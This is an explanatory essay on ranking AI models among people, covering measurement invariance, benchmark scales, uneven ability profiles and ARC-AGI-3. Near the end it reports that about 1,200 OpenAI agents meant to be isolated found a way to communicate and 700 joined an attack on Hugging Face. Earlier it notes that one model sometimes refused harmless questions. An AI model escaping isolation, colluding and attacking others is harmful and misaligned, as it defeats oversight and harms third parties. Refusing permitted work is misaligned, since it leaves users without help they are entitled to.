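The first term vanishes only when the intercepts are equal, and the remaining gap then reflects ability alone. Comparing extreme ranks also requires strict invariance, because noisier scores produce more extreme results by chance.

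### Questions that work differently for different groups

Researchers can also look for failures of invariance one question at a time. A question shows *differential item functioning* if test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues give the example of a maths question that requires advanced reading. A pupil who is still learning the language of the test may get it wrong despite being as good at maths as a classmate who gets it right.

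To find such questions, researchers compare test-takers from each group who have similar scores on the rest of the test, because a gap between the groups' pass rates on a question may just mean that one group is better at maths. Suppose that, among pupils who got 15 of the other 21 questions right, 80% of native speakers solve this one but only 50% of language learners do. The question is then probably measuring reading as well as maths.

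Zeinfeld and colleagues applied this method to chatbots. They took a 22-question chemistry test that 931 school students had sat and gave it 20 times to each of six chatbots, three from an older generation (such as GPT-4o) and three newer ones (such as GPT-5.2). Ten of the 22 questions showed differential functioning, four in the chatbots' favour and six in the students'. On the quantitative section of a university entrance exam, it was ten of 40. Two subject experts then described what eight of the chemistry questions had required. Averaging the published pass rates over those eight gives a striking contrast:

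| Questions | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Four that favoured chatbots | 46% | 89% |
| Four that favoured students | 87% | 49% |
| All 22 | 71% | 76% |

Applying the rules of chemistry consistently helps with the first four questions. For instance, many students think that table salt is made of atoms rather than ions, a mistake the chatbots mostly avoided. The other four involve incomplete diagrams of molecules, long calculations, or hints in the wording, such as a remark implying that gas volumes are proportional to the amounts of gas. Across all 22 questions, the students' and chatbots' pass rates correlate at −0.07, so the questions that students found hard were no harder than average for the chatbots.

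To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. On the entrance exam, their preferred version of the method never flagged a question. On the chemistry test, three questions caused frequent false alarms, but only one of them is among the ten. The differences between students and chatbots are therefore mostly real, though they may not hold for current models. Half of the chatbots were already old, and the newer ones scored much higher, possibly because they had seen some of the questions in training.

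More fundamentally, the method is somewhat circular. Matching test-takers by their scores on the rest of the test is fair only if most of those questions work the same way for both groups, and here nearly half may not. When comparing human groups, researchers can often start from a few "anchor" questions they have good reason to trust. It's harder to identify such questions in advance when comparing people with language models.

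### An invented test

An invented example shows how much this can matter for a rank. Suppose a test mixes recall questions with visual puzzles. The average person scores 50% on recall and 90% on puzzles, while an AI system scores 95% and 40%. The human standard deviation is 10 points on both kinds of question and on any mixture.

| Share of recall questions | Average person | AI system | AI's z-score | AI's rank among people |
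|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58 | 84 | +2.6 | top 1 in 215 |
| 53% | 69 | 69 | 0 | average |
| 20% | 82 | 51 | −3.1 | bottom 1 in 1,000 |

The AI system's performance on each kind of question is the same in every row. A test maker could give it any rank from the top 1 in 215 to the bottom 1 in 1,000 by changing the mixture of questions, and more extreme mixtures would widen that range in both directions.

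Someone who built this test for people might never notice this. A person who is 8 points above average on both recall and puzzles has a z-score of +0.8 whatever the mixture. Human norms for all three versions could look excellent, with representative samples and high reliability.

On Meredith's line, the AI's ability ξ is (95 − 50) / 10 = +4.5 when estimated from the recall questions and (40 − 90) / 10 = −5 when estimated from the puzzles. No single value of ξ can produce both scores with the human intercepts. The AI's z-score on the whole test is the average of these two estimates, weighted by the number of questions of each kind.

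(The standard deviation stays at 10 for every mixture only if people's recall and puzzle scores rise and fall together perfectly. If they correlate less strongly, the mixed scores have a smaller spread and both z-scores are even further from zero.)

### Personality tests

Sühr and colleagues used a personality questionnaire to compare people's loadings with a model's. In one item, test-takers rate how much they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things, which should reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for 6% of the variation. GPT-4's answers to this item were related about as strongly to neuroticism (0.24) as to open-mindedness.

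The loadings clearly differ, but they also describe different kinds of variation. The human loading describes differences between 470 people. GPT-4's 100 sets of answers differ only because the model picks partly at random among likely answers, which is more like asking one person the same questions 100 times, and one person's day-to-day changes needn't follow the pattern of differences between people either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those out. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that other set-ups, such as asking the model to answer as various characters, didn't produce invariance either. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, investigated this with several kinds of factor analysis.

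Models that imitate particular people seem to come closer to measurement invariance. Zhang and Ma (2025), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, studied "digital twins", models that answer surveys in place of real people. On a personality test, twins with detailed information about their originals reached configural invariance, meaning that their answers grouped into the same traits as people's answers. They did not reach metric invariance, because the strength of the connections between answers and traits differed.

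A much larger norm group doesn't help with this. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) calculated z-scores for nine models on five personality traits, using a reference group of 603,322 people, which is large enough that the human averages have almost no sampling error. The models mostly scored higher than people on traits such as conscientiousness and emotional stability, and their scores varied less than people's.

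Shao and colleagues let the models say that an item didn't apply to an AI. Even after repeated attempts, the models gave no usable answer to 25% of the extraversion items and 27% of the emotional stability items. A model's score is the average of the items it answered, while the human sample includes only people who answered all 50, so the two scores can come from different sets of questions. The researchers say they use z-scores only descriptively, without assuming measurement invariance. The z-scores can support the claim that a model's answers are more agreeable than most people's answers, but not that the model itself is more agreeable than most people.

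### Tests of ability

Personality may be an unusually bad case, because in tests of ability the correct answer is at least the same for everyone.

In *M3GIA*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a multiple-choice test of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, reading and visual skills to 480 people and 24 AI models. They fitted a factor model to the people's answers and used it to calculate a general intelligence score for each AI model. They concluded that the best AI models had reached the lower boundary of the human range in English.

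This conclusion requires scalar invariance, which the results give reason to doubt. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, scored 79.6 in reading and writing, slightly above the human average of 78.1, but 46.3 on visual questions, far below the human average of 81.1. As in the invented example, the overall result depends on weights that suit people.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of people and 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 tasks from cognitive psychology. In an *n-back* task, the test-taker sees a series of items, such as letters, and says whether each one matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. Some items are lures, which match an item at the wrong distance. Lures fooled both people and models more often than control items did, so a researcher who checked only for this effect might think that models do the task as people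 do. But the models also gave far more false alarms than people did on ordinary items that matched nothing.

Hou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the mental abilities they should draw on. These groups predicted models' results no better than random groups of the same size. If the same holds for other tests, invariance fails at the configural level, the step before comparing loadings. The evidence covers only open-weight models and tasks that the researchers had to turn into text.

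### People on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single scale for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as combining 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method to compare models that haven't taken the same tests. They borrowed it from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

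expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21, and 59% on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores, then sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

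In this method, a benchmark's difficulty corresponds to the intercept and its slope to the loading. Each benchmark has only one difficulty and one slope, so the method requires invariance between all test-takers. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. That number still predicted models' scores fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, but all of those scores came from AI models.

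The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to this scale by treating groups of them as if they were models. Its version puts average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, domain experts at 2.54 (level with Gemini 2.5 Pro), committees of experts at 2.97 and top performers at 4.53. GPT-5 is at 2.81.

To get this sensible order, the researchers had to leave out eight of the 38 benchmarks. These were tests that people find easy but models have done poorly on, such as simple visual puzzles and common-sense questions. With all 38 included, average people ranked above the domain experts.

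This happened because the groups had taken different tests, and average people had mostly taken ones that are easy for people. The method infers difficulty largely from models' scores, so a puzzle that models fail is rated as hard, and three volunteers who all solved it are rated as very capable. Experts had mostly taken science exams that are hard for people, so they had few chances to get credit for solving such puzzles. Most human groups had only two to four scores each. When the researchers filled some of the gaps with plausible guesses, most expert groups moved back above average people, and they think missing data probably explains the rest.

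More data would probably put the human groups in the right order, since experts should do at least as well as anyone else on common-sense questions, but it wouldn't settle where the models belong among those groups. People rank higher relative to models when the eight benchmarks are included than when they are excluded, just as their relative positions changed with the mixture in the invented test. The researchers limit their results to technical and scientific benchmarks.

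A successor, with results up to the end of August 2026, gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark draws on the four in different proportions. This version keeps the benchmarks that people find easy and predicts held-out scores much better than a single ability does.

The data are thin, however. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and repeated runs of the analysis at first settled on different sets of abilities. The analysts therefore added two assumptions. Experts had to be at least as good as generalists at everything, with similar rules for the other human groups, and each new model in a family was likely to be better than the last. With these assumptions, the runs agreed on the four abilities, but four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently:

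| Ability | Best models, in six runs | Best models, in the other four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Above every human group |
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | Above average people, below experts | Below average people |
| Long tasks done as an agent | About level with skilled generalists | Close to passing every human group |

Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well, so the data can't be used to choose between them. These rankings are also as of August 2026, and newer models have since done much better on abstract puzzles. People did better than the models on the fourth ability, answering questions from older benchmarks, but nobody had tested the newest models on those benchmarks.

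Using four abilities weakens the assumption of invariance but still assumes that each benchmark has the same difficulty for people and models. On one set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The analysts think such results reflect how widely models can recall facts more than their scientific ability. If so, a model and a chemist with the same scientific ability would get different scores, which would mean the intercepts are unequal.

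### Who the test-takers are

To test invariance properly, researchers need samples of both people and AI models, but it isn't clear what counts as one AI test-taker. Zeinfeld and colleagues treated every run of a chatbot as an artificial student, so their 120 test-takers came from six chatbots. The four-ability analysis counts the same model at different levels of reasoning effort as separate test-takers. Other researchers ask one model to play many people, but this may not reproduce the differences they want to study. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, four models answered a depression questionnaire as men and women. Some items worked differently for the two genders, but the pattern didn't match human data.

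The population of models is also unclear, an objection Kearns raised to studies of the general factor. It could be every model that exists, every model in wide use, or only the most capable ones. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many are modified versions of a few originals. A thousand variants of one model provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated models. By the time researchers found enough independent models, the older ones would probably be out of date.

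Invariance can fail between models as well. MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If a company trains one model further on law and another on chemistry, the law model can gain almost six times as much on the total score for the same percentage-point improvement in its subject. Sühr and colleagues argue that it would be absurd to call this a gain in general intelligence. Even if a test finds invariance across one set of models, the result might therefore not hold for the next model, which is usually the one people want to rank.

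### When people and models find the same questions hard

One possible reply is that questions that are hard for people are generally hard for models too. If the differences in difficulty between questions are the same for both, a person's score and a model's score differ in the same way as the scores of two students of different ability.

This reply is good in principle, because invariance does predict that pattern. Ho and colleagues also found some indirect support for it. A model's position on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. This would make sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. But both measures have risen quickly over time, so they would correlate strongly anyway.

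Direct comparisons are less encouraging. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 between how likely models and people were to answer reading questions correctly, on the set of questions where the correlations were highest. On questions from an American medical licensing exam, the best signals from models' answers correlated with human difficulty at only about 0.3, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026). When the researchers instead asked models which of two questions was harder, the best correlation was 0.42. Models may therefore be able to partly predict which questions are difficult for people, even if the same questions aren't difficult for models.

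*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes, somewhat more favourably, that models can preserve much of the human order of question difficulty, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. It also finds that difficulty varies less from question to question for models than for people, which is a failure of invariance even when the order is the same.

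A perfect match wouldn't be conclusive either. If a model had memorised the answers to a random half of the questions of each kind, it would do better on every kind, which could look like greater ability. Tests of invariance compare questions with each other, so they can't detect an advantage that is the same on every question.

Full invariance is rare even between human groups, and psychometricians often settle for *partial invariance*, in which some questions work the same way for both groups and others don't. They estimate the difference in ability from the invariant questions and give each group its own intercepts or loadings for the others. In the chemistry study, leaving out the ten flagged questions raises the students' average from 71% to 73% and the chatbots' from 76% to 85%. If the other 12 questions are invariant, comparing the groups on those questions is fairer than comparing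 them on the whole test.

Leaving out the flagged questions also narrows the comparison, because they included most of the questions that the experts said required reading diagrams or doing long calculations. Both skills are part of chemistry, so a ranking of chatbots among students on the remaining questions covers only part of the subject.

The invented test can't be repaired even in this way. Its scores fit a brilliant AI whose ability the puzzles understate just as well as a hopeless one whose ability the recall questions overstate. Without an independent reason to trust one kind of question over the other, a researcher can only report the two results separately.

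## What one rank does to an uneven profile

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and could rank an AI system fairly among people on each ability, they would still need a rule for combining the separate ranks into an overall rank. For an uneven system, the choice of rule can matter more than the scores.

### Ways of combining ranks

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores, 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, are enough to show the problem. Treat the two norm groups as one population for now, although the mathematics group consists of contestants and the visual one of ordinary adults. Assume also that the two abilities correlate at 0.5 in people. If each rule is applied to people as well as to the model, the model's overall rank comes out like this:

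| Rule | Model's combined z-score | Percentile rank among people |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest ability only | 1.99 | 96 |
| Average, with mathematics counted three times | 1.24 | 92 |
| Plain average | 0.49 | 71 |
| Average, with visual reasoning counted three times | −0.27 | 38 |
| Weakest ability only | −1.02 | 25 |

(On an ordinary normal curve, 0.49 would be the 69th percentile. The model does slightly better than that because few people are far from average in both abilities at once, so people's averages are less spread out than their separate scores.)

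Each rule suits some purpose. The weakest ability matters most if the system has to do every part of a job alone, while the strongest matters most if people can give it only the parts it is good at. An employer might weight abilities by the hours a worker in the job spends using each.

The weights also decide how the model compares with a particular person. If mathematics has weight w and visual reasoning has weight 1 − w, the model's combined score is

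1.99w − 1.02(1 − w)

A person who is exactly average in both abilities scores 0 whatever the weights, so the model scores higher if w is above 0.34. A person one standard deviation above average in both always scores 1, and the model scores higher than that only if w is above 0.67.

The same thing happens with any number of abilities. If a system leads a person on one ability and trails on another, either can rank higher, depending on which ability gets nearly all the weight. The weights don't matter only if the system or the person leads on every ability. Under the assumptions above, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats about 15% of people at both abilities, and about 2% of people beat it at both. For the other 82%, the order depends on the weights. Adding more abilities can only increase that share.

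### The jaggedness index

The jaggedness paper by Morris and colleagues keeps the average but adds a second number for how uneven the profile is. They first limit every z-score to the range from −3 to 3, so that one enormous lead doesn't swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the z-scores:

J = √(average of (z − mean z)²)

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores are each 1.50 away from their mean of 0.49, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 have a mean of 1.38, so its index is 0.91. A system has an index of 0 if it leads people by the same distance on every ability, or if it trails them by the same distance on every ability.

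Individual people also have uneven profiles, so their index is above 0. If the two abilities correlate at 0.5, the gap between a person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 1. The average gap is about 0.8, which gives an index of 0.4. A gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 3.01, occurs in about one person in 380, while one as large as Gemini 3 Pro's occurs in about one in 14.

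The newer model is no more uneven by this measure than many mathematically talented people, though the gap between its two percentile ranks would be larger if both tests used the general public as the norm group.

### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence and gives each 10 points, divided among narrower skills. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2 points each. A system with all 100 points counts as AGI.

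| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57 measures how much of a fixed list of tasks the model can do, not the percentage of adults it outperforms, so it is closer to a criterion-referenced score than to a percentile rank. No ability can earn more than 10 points, so superhuman mathematics can't make up for a weakness elsewhere.

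The total still doesn't show which abilities are strong or weak. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling yesterday's conversation or a film from last weekend. A well-educated adult with the same deficit could score up to 90 points but would struggle in almost any job. A system with 5.7 points in every ability would also total 57, but it would be good at quite different things from GPT-5.

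Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. GPT-5 would score 90% if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, and 27% if only the three memory abilities did.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a rule that penalises imbalance. It uses a family of averages in which a parameter p controls how much low scores matter:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

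This is the plain average when p = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) as p approaches 0. GPT-5's total falls from 58%, in the version of the scores used there, to nearly zero under the geometric mean. Combining the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 gives GPT-5 24% and lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

The paper supports the 24% figure by citing scores of about 10% and 18% for versions of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles than ARC-AGI-1. This is weak support because percentages on unrelated tests have no common unit. A rule that gives extra weight to low scores is also very sensitive to which abilities are included. Without long-term memory storage, the geometric mean of GPT-5's other nine scores is 58%.

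### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a better formula would not resolve these disagreements, because no correct formula exists.

They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. A system can be good at achieving one goal in one environment and bad at another, and the number of possible goals and environments is enormous. Producing a single number requires sorting them into types, weighting each type, and choosing how to combine the results. Several choices are reasonable at every step, so if one method gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another method that is about as plausible will always give a very different number.

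Using the human pattern as the standard doesn't solve this, in their view. People find language easy and abstract logic hard, and they forget most of what they learn. A different species could choose a different list of basic abilities, and people would do badly on it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence *familiar* or *strange* depending on how closely it resembles ours. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to people than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant systems", which are far above people in some areas and far below them in others. Such a system could become superhuman in many areas without ever resembling an ordinary person.

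A ridiculous mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence. An image classifier might take a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions and we still consider them intelligent. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that a system has the other abilities a person with that score would have.

*CogGym (2026)*, a collection of human cognition experiments adapted for AI, suggests that models from competing companies can differ from people in similar ways. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly matched people's judgments on the same experiments and failed to match them on the same ones. Both were too confident where people gave graded answers. Newer models have since replaced both, and a judgment that differs from people's isn't necessarily worse.

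Part of the argument is weaker for people than for AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly. That view is hard to reconcile with a century of evidence for the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. When abilities correlate strongly, most sensible ways of weighting them put people in roughly the same order, so the choice of weighting matters less. But this doesn't help to place Gemini 2.5 Pro among people, because its profile doesn't fit the human pattern that makes the weightings agree.

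Choosing weights for a particular purpose can also make them less arbitrary. A law firm, for example, can weight a system's scores by the hours its staff spend on each kind of task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this, since they say that generality is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. They argue against ranking by overall intelligence, where there is no particular purpose to determine the weights.

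### Best answers and consistent answers

A system can have several ranks even on one ability, depending on whether testers count its best, typical or worst answer. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to measure the difference. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions, such as counting objects in four similar pictures, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right at least once in 16 attempts at a family (four per question), and how often it would be right all 16 times.

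| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

All five models look about equally good when judged by their best answers, but the best is five times as consistent as the worst. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try. The gap grows to 29.4 points when every answer has to be right, partly because Claude sometimes refused harmless questions.

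The models usually didn't lack the ability altogether. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with just one and answered the other three correctly every time. Often several models failed on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models tested did.

Nobody measured whether people are more reliable than these models. On the questions that remained in the final test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than most of these models' single-try scores. Even that figure is inflated, because Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that fewer than three of the four human testers answered correctly, though they had also picked questions that models tend to get wrong. If a person's mistakes were unrelated to each other, someone with 90.8% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only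 21% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster on particular questions, which would raise the 21%, but without repeated human trials there is no norm group for consistency.

A model's profile can also change with how much reasoning it does before answering. At its low reasoning setting, Gemini 4 Carbon answered all 16 correctly in 55.1% of the mathematical and algorithmic families and 66.8% of the visual ones. At its high setting, the figures were 97.5% and 69.9%. The model is weaker at mathematics than at vision on the low setting but much stronger at mathematics on the high one, so a single rank would have to specify the setting.

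### ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent change in any model's profile came on a test designed around what people do easily. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level a system completes, it is

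(actions the human baseline needed / actions the system needed)²

A system that completes a level with twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but the total can't exceed 100%. A low score could therefore mean that a system failed most levels or that it needed far more actions than the baseline to complete some.

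The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games because it accepted a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. Many had six or more solvers, but a person chosen at random would probably fail some of the games.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other setup uses OpenAI's own tools to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's tools and about 30 points lower with the standard setup, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

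Either setup is defensible. The standard one is the same for every company, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But people remember what they were thinking a minute ago without writing it down, so preserving a model's reasoning may be the fairer comparison with them.

With the company's tools, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra's rank among everyone who tried would be higher. Its rank would be much lower if cost counted. The run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000, or around $340 per game if it covered the 55 games in that set. The human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

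ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) was impressed but expected many problems on open-ended tasks.

### Whether profiles are growing smoother

The problem of combining ranks may disappear if AI systems' weaknesses do. The jaggedness index fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests they could. Under the earlier assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro beats about 68% of people at both mathematics and visual reasoning, and the share of people who rank above or below the model depending on how the two skills are weighted falls from 82% to 31%.

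GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got all 16 answers right in 92.5% of the mathematical families on Humanity's First Exam and 73.9% of the visual ones. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 98.3% and 90.2%, shrinking the gap from about 19 points to 8. The visual figures are uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, but together with the ARC-AGI-3 results, they make it hard to treat any current weakness as permanent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting every reported weakness on each new model.

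But the tests' ceilings alone would have made the index fall. The AIME has 15 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged 13.2, so its mathematics z-score could rise by at most 0.5, while its visual z-score could rise by 2.6. Almost any large improvement on these two tests had to make the profile look smoother. A model with full marks on both would have an index of 0.47, regardless of any ability beyond what the tests measure. Harder tests wouldn't entirely solve this, because the index counts all leads of more than three standard deviations as the same. It could therefore keep falling even as a system's mathematics improved far beyond that point.

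Models may also be improving mostly at what companies measure. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that models remain weak in abilities that leave few traces in training data, such as monitoring one's own thinking, changing strategy and understanding other people's feelings. They find that the benchmarks companies publish with new models rarely test these abilities, so a profile based on those benchmarks would make a model's abilities look more even than they are.

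As further evidence, they compare the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with the length it completes 50% of the time. The 50% length rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, but the ratio of the 80% length to the 50% length stayed at about 0.2. For people the ratio is 0.04, so their success rate falls much more gradually as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap that hasn't closed, perhaps because people notice and correct their mistakes. But the lower ratio could also be seen as a weakness in people. At a ratio of 0.04, someone who completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 80% only on tasks of about 38 minutes, compared with about three hours for the model.

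Some recent models are still extremely uneven. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November 2026, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. All three tests belong to one series and are meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It represents tasks as points on a line and assumes that the system has the right answer at randomly scattered points. Between these known points, the system estimates answers from the nearest ones, so its error is small near a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Training adds more known points. Doubling their density halves both the average gap and the spread in gap lengths, so some gaps remain several times longer than the average. The system then makes smaller errors everywhere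 but stays just as uneven relative to its average.

Real tasks don't lie on a line, but the distinction matters for human ranks. People's scores are a fixed standard, so a system whose errors keep shrinking can eventually beat nearly everyone on every ability in a list while still being much better at some than at others. From then on, the choice of weights would hardly affect its rank on that list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen across all abilities, because they expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI systems are built so differently from brains. Morris and colleagues also expect the unevenness to last, but think a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

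## Dangerous abilities that a human rank leaves out

An overall rank covers only the abilities on its list, however they are weighted. Many such lists come from research on people, and Morris and colleagues warn that using these lists may lead testers to overlook important skills that only machines have. Tests for the general public also omit rare skills, such as breaking into computer networks. Some harms require several abilities at once, so separate ranks for each ability are a poor guide to them. Ability ranks also don't measure how a system tends to behave.

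### Speed, copies and breadth

If nobody can do a task, people's scores have no spread, and a model that can do it has an infinite z-score. The jaggedness index caps z-scores at 3 to avoid this, but then a task that no person can do counts the same as one that about one person in 740 can.

The number of copies causes similar trouble, because every person in every norm group has exactly one. Suppose a model does office work precisely as well as the median worker, so its percentile rank is 50. The worker puts in 40 hours a week for 48 weeks, or 1,920 hours a year. The model needs no rest and can run for all 8,760 hours. Suppose also that it works ten times as fast. (GPT-4 reportedly needed only 1/120 of the time allowed for the bar exam.)

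| Workforce | Work done in a year, in worker-years |
|---|---|
| One median worker | 1 |
| One copy of the model, at human speed | 4.6 |
| One copy, ten times as fast | 46 |
| 1,000 copies, ten times as fast | 45,600 |

The percentile rank is 50 in every row, since the quality of each piece of work is the same.

The last row assumes that the work divides perfectly between the copies, which is rare. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, 1,000 copies finish it only about ten times as fast as one copy does:

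speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 1,000) = 9.9

The 1,000 copies then do the work of about 450 people instead of 45,600. They would still need only about 19 hours to finish a project that takes one worker a year.

Extra copies of a model don't necessarily produce better work, just as a thousand average chess players wouldn't beat a grandmaster by voting on each move. Copies help most when a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. If each attempt at a problem has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. This calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently, but copies of one model often get stuck on the same question, as on Humanity's First Exam.

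Copies can also work together, which testing a single agent would not measure. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached on their own, often because some gathered information for the rest at the risk of failing their own tasks.

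Breadth is harder to quantify. If it takes ten years to become an average member of a profession, someone would need 200 years to become average in 20 of them. A model at the 50th percentile in all 20 would have a combination of skills that no person has ever had, even though each rank would be unremarkable. It could find a software solution to a chemistry problem without having to hire a programmer and explain the chemistry.

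Organisations have this kind of breadth, so they are probably a fairer comparison for such a system than a person is. But a percentile rank among organisations would need a norm group that had all taken the same test, and human norms are scores of individuals.

All of these advantages depend on price. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost far more per game than the human testers did, and few people would pay for a thousand copies at that price if they could hire humans instead. A percentile rank doesn't take this cost into account.

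### Skills that no public norm covers

A representative sample of adults would be almost useless for measuring skill at breaking into well-defended computer networks, because nearly everyone would score zero. Few people could form a useful norm group, and many of the best work for intelligence agencies or criminals and are unlikely to volunteer. Testers therefore mostly use fixed targets or small groups of experts.

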